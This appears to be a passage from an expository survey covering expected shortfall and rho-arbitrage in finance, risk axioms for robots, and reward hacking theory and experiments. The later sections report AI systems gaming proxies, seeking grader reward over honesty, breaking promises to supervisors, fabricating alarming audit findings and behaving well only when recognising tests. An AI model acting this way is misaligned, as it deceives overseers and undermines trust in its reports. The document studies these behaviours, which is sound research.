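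Expected shortfall still offers some protection. It is never lower than a position's average loss, so a position that loses money on average can't have negative risk. Herdegen and colleagues prove that expected shortfall rejects any position that can lose money and has no average profit, once the position is made large enough. This result doesn't apply to the insurance contract, which earns 2.9 on average and is therefore a good bet for someone who can afford the losses and has the probabilities right. If the chance of a crash were really 5%, the contract would lose 2 on average.

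### Where such positions exist

The theorem matters only if markets offer these positions, and Armstrong and Brigo get different answers for different markets. When returns follow a normal distribution, the expected shortfall of a position at the 99% level is

2.665 × standard deviation − average profit.

A position that costs nothing therefore needs an average profit of at least 2.665 standard deviations. Suppose someone borrows to buy a fund whose return beats the interest rate by 7 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The average profit is only 0.41 standard deviations. Armstrong and Brigo consider 2.665 unrealistic for investments of a year or less, so expected shortfall works well for these investments.

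The opposite is true in complete markets, where traders can buy or sell any payoff that depends on future prices. There, a ρ-arbitrage for expected shortfall at the 95% level exists if insurance against some event costs at least 20 times its average payout, or 100 times at the 99% level. In the Black–Scholes model, a standard model of option prices, the ratio of price to average payout grows without bound for deeper and rarer crashes, provided that shares earn more than the interest rate on average. A ρ-arbitrage therefore exists in that model whatever the level.

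Armstrong and Brigo had already shown that a limit on expected shortfall can also fail to constrain traders who dislike losses, if each additional loss bothers them less than the one before. Prospect theory describes people this way. Suppose a trader's displeasure is the square root of the loss. A 1% chance of losing 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 both have an average loss of 1, but the trader's average displeasure is 0.1 for the first and only 0.001 for the second. The trader can therefore make the disaster rarer and larger until it hardly matters to them. In markets like the Black–Scholes one, a limit on expected shortfall does not lower the highest expected utility this trader can approach.

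Real markets lie between these cases. Armstrong and Brigo used prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from five days in February 2014, and included the gap between buying and selling prices. They needed probabilities for the index to calculate risk, so they tried one model based on past returns and another fitted to option prices. On every day and with both models, they found positions with negative expected shortfall, even when they calculated it over only the worst 0.4% of cases.

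This is decent evidence that the problem isn't just a product of idealized markets, but it comes from one index in one week. The results also depend heavily on the probability model, and they can vary even when the model is the same. For 10 February, the smallest vulnerable tail was 0.19% of cases in one simulation and less than 0.01% in another with the same model.

Some of these opportunities may also be errors in the model. *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) proves that, for any coherent measure, the lowest achievable risk is minus infinity for some finite samples. If one share happens to beat another on every day in the sample, buying the first and selling the second looks like a profit without risk, and the optimizer recommends making the trade as large as possible. With two equally good shares and five days of data, this happens one time in 16.

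The theorem assumes that traders can buy or sell unlimited amounts at the same price. In practice, a trader who sold thousands of insurance contracts would push the price down. Once the price in the example fell below 2, each new contract would have positive risk. This would limit the trader's position, but the position could still be large enough to ruin the bank.

A bank can also check the limit throughout the trading period. If a trader may hold only the underlying shares, each check in effect caps the holding, which constrains the trader unless the shares have an extraordinarily high return for their risk. Repeated checks don't solve the problem if the trader can also use options, because the trader can replace one position with another that passes the next check.

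### Stricter limits for larger positions

Armstrong and Brigo suggest convex risk measures, which Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied introduced in 2002. These replace positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a single axiom, convexity. Under convexity, the risk of an equal mix of two positions must not exceed the average of their risks. These measures still never penalize diversification, but doubling a position can more than double its risk.

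Convexity isn't enough, since expected shortfall is convex. Herdegen and Khan therefore add an axiom called strong sensitivity to large losses, which requires any position that could lose money to have positive risk once it is large enough. They propose a variant of expected shortfall that satisfies it. The variant belongs to a family of measures that calculate expected shortfall for many sizes of tail, subtract a fixed allowance from each, and take the largest result. If the allowance for the worst 0.1% of cases is 10,000, a hundred insurance contracts that lose 9,700 in those cases stay within it, but a thousand contracts lose 97,000, so their risk is at least 87,000.

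The other remedy limits expected utility, using a utility function that the risk manager chooses. For example, the bank could ignore gains, square each loss, and require the average squared loss to stay below 10,000. One insurance contract has an average squared loss of 0.001 × 97² ≈ 9.4. The average squared loss grows with the square of the number of contracts, so the trader can sell at most 32.

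Any exponent above 1 would also eventually stop the trader. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, with finitely many assets and unlimited trading at fixed prices, such a limit fails only if the market offers a possible profit with no chance of loss. But the exponent and the limit are free parameters. With an exponent of 1.1 and the same limit of 10,000, the trader could sell about 23,800 contracts. The theorem rules out infinite positions, but the bank still has to decide how large a position it can survive.

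The insurance contracts meet the first half of the test for "misled", because every coherence axiom holds and measured risk falls while the possible disaster grows. This case also comes closer to the second half than the earlier cases did, since regulators made expected shortfall an official measure of risk. But they didn't rely on it alone. The Basel Committee also proposed calibrating it to periods of financial stress and allowing for markets in which assets are hard to sell. Armstrong and Brigo show what a trader could do, but don't document anyone doing it.

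### Risk axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone propose that robots assess risk by similar axioms. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause, and they ask how a sensible agency would set the deposit. To the four coherence axioms they add two more:

- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of both is exactly the sum of their separate risks.
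- Law invariance: two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs are equally risky.

The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of expected shortfall at different levels. They range from the plain average cost to the worst case. The designer chooses the weights, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning them from how people judge risk in the same setting.

Their best argument for axioms is an example in which a common formula goes wrong. Many roboticists add the variance of the cost to its average. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four. The first is never worse, but it scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, while the second scores 2.75 + 0.69 = 3.44. The robot picks the controller with the lower score, which is the second, so the formula violates the monotonicity axiom.

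Positive homogeneity is harder to defend. Majumdar and Pavone argue that multiplying every cost by the same factor only changes the units. But the axiom also applies when the losses themselves grow, such as when a robot causes a hundred times as much damage. A measure without positive homogeneity can also be used with new units, because its designer can convert an allowance of $10,000 into 1,000,000 cents.

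The axiom also excludes a measure that control engineers already use. Entropic risk is

(1/θ) log E[e^(θ × cost)],

where E is the average and θ sets how strongly the measure penalizes large costs. With θ at 0.01, one of the trader's insurance contracts has an entropic risk of −2.8, but ten have a risk of 284. This is the kind of convex measure that Armstrong and Brigo recommend, and it rejects the position after a modest increase in size.

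Majumdar and Pavone are less sure of the axioms about combining risks. A humanoid robot may receive one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't do these separately, so it is unclear what adding their individual risks would mean.

Robots make decisions in sequence, which causes a further problem. Suppose a robot measures risk by the average cost in the worst two-thirds of cases and accepts a plan if that average is zero or less. Sun and rain are equally likely. The plan costs 0 if it is sunny. In rain, it costs 20 one time in three and saves 20 otherwise.

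| When the robot assesses the plan | Worst two-thirds of cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| After learning that it is sunny | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After learning that it is rainy | 20, −20 | 0 |
| Before knowing the weather | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

The robot rejects the plan before it knows the weather, although it would accept the plan in any weather. Majumdar and Pavone recommend calculating the risk one step at a time, starting from the last step. The robot would then assign a risk of 0 to each kind of weather and combine these into an overall risk of 0. They acknowledge that the result is hard to interpret. Over two steps, for example, it can involve the worst 5% of cases within the worst 5% of cases.

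### Training language models on their worst answers

Developers of language models have begun to use the same measures. They usually make a model safer by training it to be helpful while limiting the average harm of its answers, as scored by a learned model. Suppose one chatbot gives an answer with a harm score of 1 in 10% of conversations, and another gives one with a score of 100 in 0.1% of them. Both average 0.1. But over the worst 1% of conversations, the first averages 1 and the second averages 10.

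*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average harm with a comparison of whole distributions of harm scores. The trained model's scores should be no worse than a reference model's at any point, from the mildest answers to the most harmful. Developers can weight some parts of the distribution more heavily, for example to be stricter about the worst answers in a medical product. In the paper's tests, the method made models more robust to safety violations while keeping them about as helpful.

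*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds expected shortfall to the standard training objective, so that a model learns to avoid answers with very low rewards. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies a step-by-step risk measure to a method that trains directly on people's comparisons. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers what to do when some feedback is unreliable. The last two papers cite the original paper on coherence.

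### Which parts of the finance result carry over

Even outside markets, frequent small gains can offset a rare disaster. Suppose the worst 5% of a chatbot's conversations consist of 0.1% of all conversations, with a reward of −97 each, and another 4.9%, with a reward of 3 each. The average over this tail is 1. A second chatbot gets 0 throughout its worst 5% and never does anything terrible. Training on expected shortfall alone would favour the first. This offsetting matters less if developers score harm separately and never give a harmless answer a score below zero, because good answers then can't make up for dangerous ones.

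Errors in estimated probabilities also carry over from finance to AI. An optimizer can choose a share that looks safe because of a lucky sample, and a language model can similarly find a dangerous answer that its reward model scores highly. Because of its high score, the answer is left out of the measured tail of bad outcomes, so giving that tail more weight doesn't help.

Scaling up without limit depends much more on markets. An AI system that trades, lends money or sells insurance might be able to take ten thousand times as much of the same gamble at the same price, within the limits of demand, but a delivery robot can't. Developers can get a similar effect by running many copies of one system. If the copies fail independently, their losses partly average out. But if they share a flaw that the same event triggers, a thousand copies lose a thousand times as much at once as one copy would.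 Under a positively homogeneous measure, this is no worse per copy than a single failure.

A chatbot's users can also change how often its failures occur, whereas Armstrong and Brigo's trader chooses a position but can't make a crash more likely. Expected shortfall at the 95% level allows for an outcome becoming up to 20 times as likely as in the data. But a user who finds a prompt that reliably produces a dangerous answer can send it every time, even if it appears only once in a million ordinary conversations.

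## Requiring that an objective cannot be gamed

Most of the repairs so far block a known manipulation, such as listing the same dataset twice to collect a larger payment. Designers might prefer to block every manipulation at once by making resistance to optimization an axiom. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) states such an axiom and proves that almost no proxy satisfies it. Later work sets weaker requirements and gets guarantees by limiting how far training may move an agent from familiar behaviour.

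### Unhackable proxies

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The true reward measures how well a policy does what the designers want. A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Suppose there are three policies and two candidate proxies:

| Policy | True reward | First proxy | Second proxy |
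|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first proxy is hackable because switching from R to Q raises it from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. An optimizer that starts at P might move to R first, which raises both rewards, and only later find Q. The second proxy is unhackable on these three policies, but it may still lead to a mediocre result because an optimizer that reaches Q gains no proxy reward by moving to R.

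Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because it then earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

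### Why chance rules out almost every proxy

These examples assume that the agent never acts at random. The main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that act at random. On that set, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

The second proxy in the table can be gamed if the agent can randomize between policies. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start and follows R with probability 75% and P otherwise. Its true reward is then 1.5 and its proxy reward is 0.75. Switching to Q raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

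The proof for agents that can mix whole policies works the same way. The agent must follow R half the time to match Q's true reward, and all the time to match Q's proxy reward. Any mixture between these two has a higher true reward than Q but a lower proxy reward. A proxy can avoid this only if the two mixtures are the same for every policy, in which case the rewards are equivalent.

The proof is harder for agents that choose an action at each step, but its geometric idea is simple. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward there times how often the policy takes that action in that situation. One can therefore treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts, and a reward as a direction in the same space. If the true and proxy rewards point in different directions, some moves in this space increase one expected reward and decrease the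 other.

Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, while the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0.9 for the kitchen. If the robot becomes 19 percentage points more likely to clean the attic and 20 points less likely to clean the kitchen, the proxy rises by 0.01 and the true reward falls by 0.01. When an agent can vary its behaviour a little in every direction, some change will always raise the proxy and lower the true reward, unless the rewards are trivial or equivalent.

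Because small variations are enough, it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But a small variation may do very little harm, and the axiom treats a loss of 0.01 the same as a catastrophe. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change. A hackable proxy therefore need not lead to hacking in practice.

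### What finite sets of policies allow

If the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward almost always exists. The proof gradually turns the true reward's direction until two policies tie, as Q and R do under the second proxy. Turning it any further would reverse their order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if all the policies' visit counts lie on one line. For example, if Q were a coin toss between P and R, its value would be halfway between theirs under every reward. A proxy could then only agree with the true ranking, reverse it, or make all three tie.

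A company that picks one of ten saved versions of a model is choosing from a finite set, so the proof applies to that choice. It doesn't apply to the training that produced them, because training adjusts probabilities continuously. The proof also starts from the true reward, so it doesn't help designers who can't write that reward down.

The 2026 paper also shows that a correct reward isn't enough if the agent plans with an incorrect model of the world. The agent may prefer the worse of two policies because it mispredicts their consequences. This mistake can be unavoidable even with finitely many policies. Such errors are one reason Heitzig and Potham's robot maximizes human power only softly.

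### Objectives that leave something out

The theorem about unhackable proxies doesn't show that optimization will find a harmful policy, or how harmful it would be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
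- The proxy omits at least one attribute and never changes.
- The robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

They prove that the robot eventually brings utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The last assumption typically holds when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources.

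Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus quality, and no attribute can fall below 0:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
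|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy improves throughout, but utility rises and then falls below its starting value. Utility would end at 14.14 whichever two attributes the designers picked. The floor of 0 limits the loss here, but without such floors the loss could be unlimited.

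The argument depends heavily on the assumption about competition. That assumption fits a recommender, which has less room for everything else when it shows more advertisements. It may not fit a chess program, which can get better at chess without using up anything its users value.

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Impact penalties have a similar aim. Both approaches are difficult because they must protect attributes that nobody has listed.

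The other remedy is to let people update the proxy. At the start of the example, a little attention spent on revenue or quality adds seven times as much utility as the same attention spent on diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is a good choice. Once all four attributes reach 5, utility is 20, the highest possible. No shift of attention can then add utility, so people should switch the robot off.

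This guarantee requires a robot that doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective. If the robot might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

### Proxies that only have to correlate

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers choose proxies that seem to track the true objective under ordinary behavior. Average speed, for example, seems a good proxy for traffic flow because the two usually rise together when people drive normally. They therefore require only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, such as normal driving. They say reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

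They prove that

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If the base policy gives answer i with probability qᵢ and the new one gives it with probability pᵢ, then χ² = Σ pᵢ²/qᵢ − 1.

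For example, suppose P, Q and R from the first table are three answers a chatbot can give, and the base policy gives each a third of the time. The first proxy's correlation with the true reward is then 0.5.

| New policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q two-thirds of the time, R one-third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Always Q | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
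| Always R | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The policy with the highest proxy reward always gives Q, and it earns as much true reward as the base policy. The proxy is therefore not hackable under the new definition, although it is under the old one. The guarantee supports choosing this policy, which stays closer to the base policy. It gives designers no reason to choose the best policy, which always gives R, because the proxy doesn't show that R is better.

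The guarantee is useful mainly because correlation under the base policy barely depends on rare answers. Suppose a dangerous answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy and a high proxy reward. A policy that always gives this answer has a χ² divergence of about a million from the base policy. With a correlation of 0.5, the proxy reward would have to rise by 866 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. The KL divergence, which developers usually penalize, would be only 13.8, so a high enough proxy reward could outweigh that penalty much more easily.

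Laidlaw and colleagues also measure how far one policy has moved from another by comparing how often each reaches every combination of situation and action. The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies would take in the same situation, so it can be small even when the outcomes differ greatly. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time led to very different blood sugar levels. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

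They tested several penalties with proxies known to go wrong. In the traffic simulation, for example, cars controlled by the policy blocked the on-ramps so that vehicles already on the highway could go faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
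| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimization without a penalty did much worse than the base policy on every task, and optimization with the new penalty did better than the base policy on all of them. But the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight for these results. The theorem suggests a weight for designers who don't have the true reward, but they would need to know the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

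### How much optimization a reward model can take

People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so researchers usually study over-optimization with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They train a smaller reward model as the proxy, optimize a language model against it, and check the answers with the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this design to show that the gold score follows a predictable curve as the language model moves away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

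R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Whatever the two constants are, it is back where it started when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score the model could reach at a given distance. It raised only the proxy score, so in these experiments it did little more than stopping earlier would have done. Larger language models performed better overall but over-optimized by similar amounts.

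Developers can't avoid the problem just by training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a new law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Such a law could help developers decide when to stop optimizing against the proxy, or whether to collect more comparisons first.

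The gold model is also a proxy, though. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot directly on their gold model because they found that it could also be gamed with enough optimization. These experiments are therefore good evidence about the gap between two reward models, but less direct evidence about how far a reward model is from what people want.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) describe work at Anthropic in which they trained a small model to look for hidden bad behaviour in other models. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and made half of the training targets harmless. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much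 larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept false alarms rare. The new reward was more robust in these tests, but no theorem shows that it can't be gamed.

### What a trained model pursues

Even a perfect objective doesn't determine what a trained model will pursue. Training scores a model only in the situations that come up, and models with different aims can earn the same scores there. One agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a video game level, but it learned to run to the right instead. The reward was fine, but the training levels didn't distinguish the two behaviours.

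A language model might learn to do whatever it expects its grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model behaves the same as one that tries to follow the developers' intentions. The two may behave differently when grading is flawed or absent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which finishing meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

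They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

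The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations. Models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

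This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, because the two copies differ mainly in the beliefs the researchers gave them. When the researchers had trained a model to please a particular party, the method also correctly identified that party. But the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The results also don't show how often the released o3, which had safety training, seeks reward.

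### Which traits spread during training

One explanation for this trend is that reward-seeking works in many environments. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes, split evenly among ten environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can earn reward in at most 100 episodes. With a hundred environments, that falls to ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 episodes in either case.

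*Physics of RL* makes a similar argument with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is diverse enough. If real training works the same way, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, training it on more varied situations, could help reward-seeking dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one about varied training.

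Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are encouraging evidence about behaviour but weaker evidence about motives, because a model that recognised the benchmarks as tests could also do well on them by seeking reward.

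Designers can also seek guarantees about the finished model instead of its objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing one proxy with many specific requirements, each with its own test data and pass mark. A self-driving car, for example, might have to imitate ordinary drivers well enough and avoid rare hazards, and doing better at the first can't make up for failing the second. Developers train on some requirements and test the finished model on others drawn from the same source.

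The paper calculates how many new requirements such a test needs. Suppose a model scores 0 on a requirement it passes and otherwise the square of how far it misses the pass mark, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple method then needs 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples to estimate the difference between the average scores on training requirements and on requirements in general to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Another method needs fewer examples when the desired error is small.

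This guarantee holds however the developers trained the model, but it covers only average performance on the kinds of requirements they sample from. A model could fail a rare but vital requirement and still score well. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every requirement, and the estimate would then be accurate only for its behaviour during tests.
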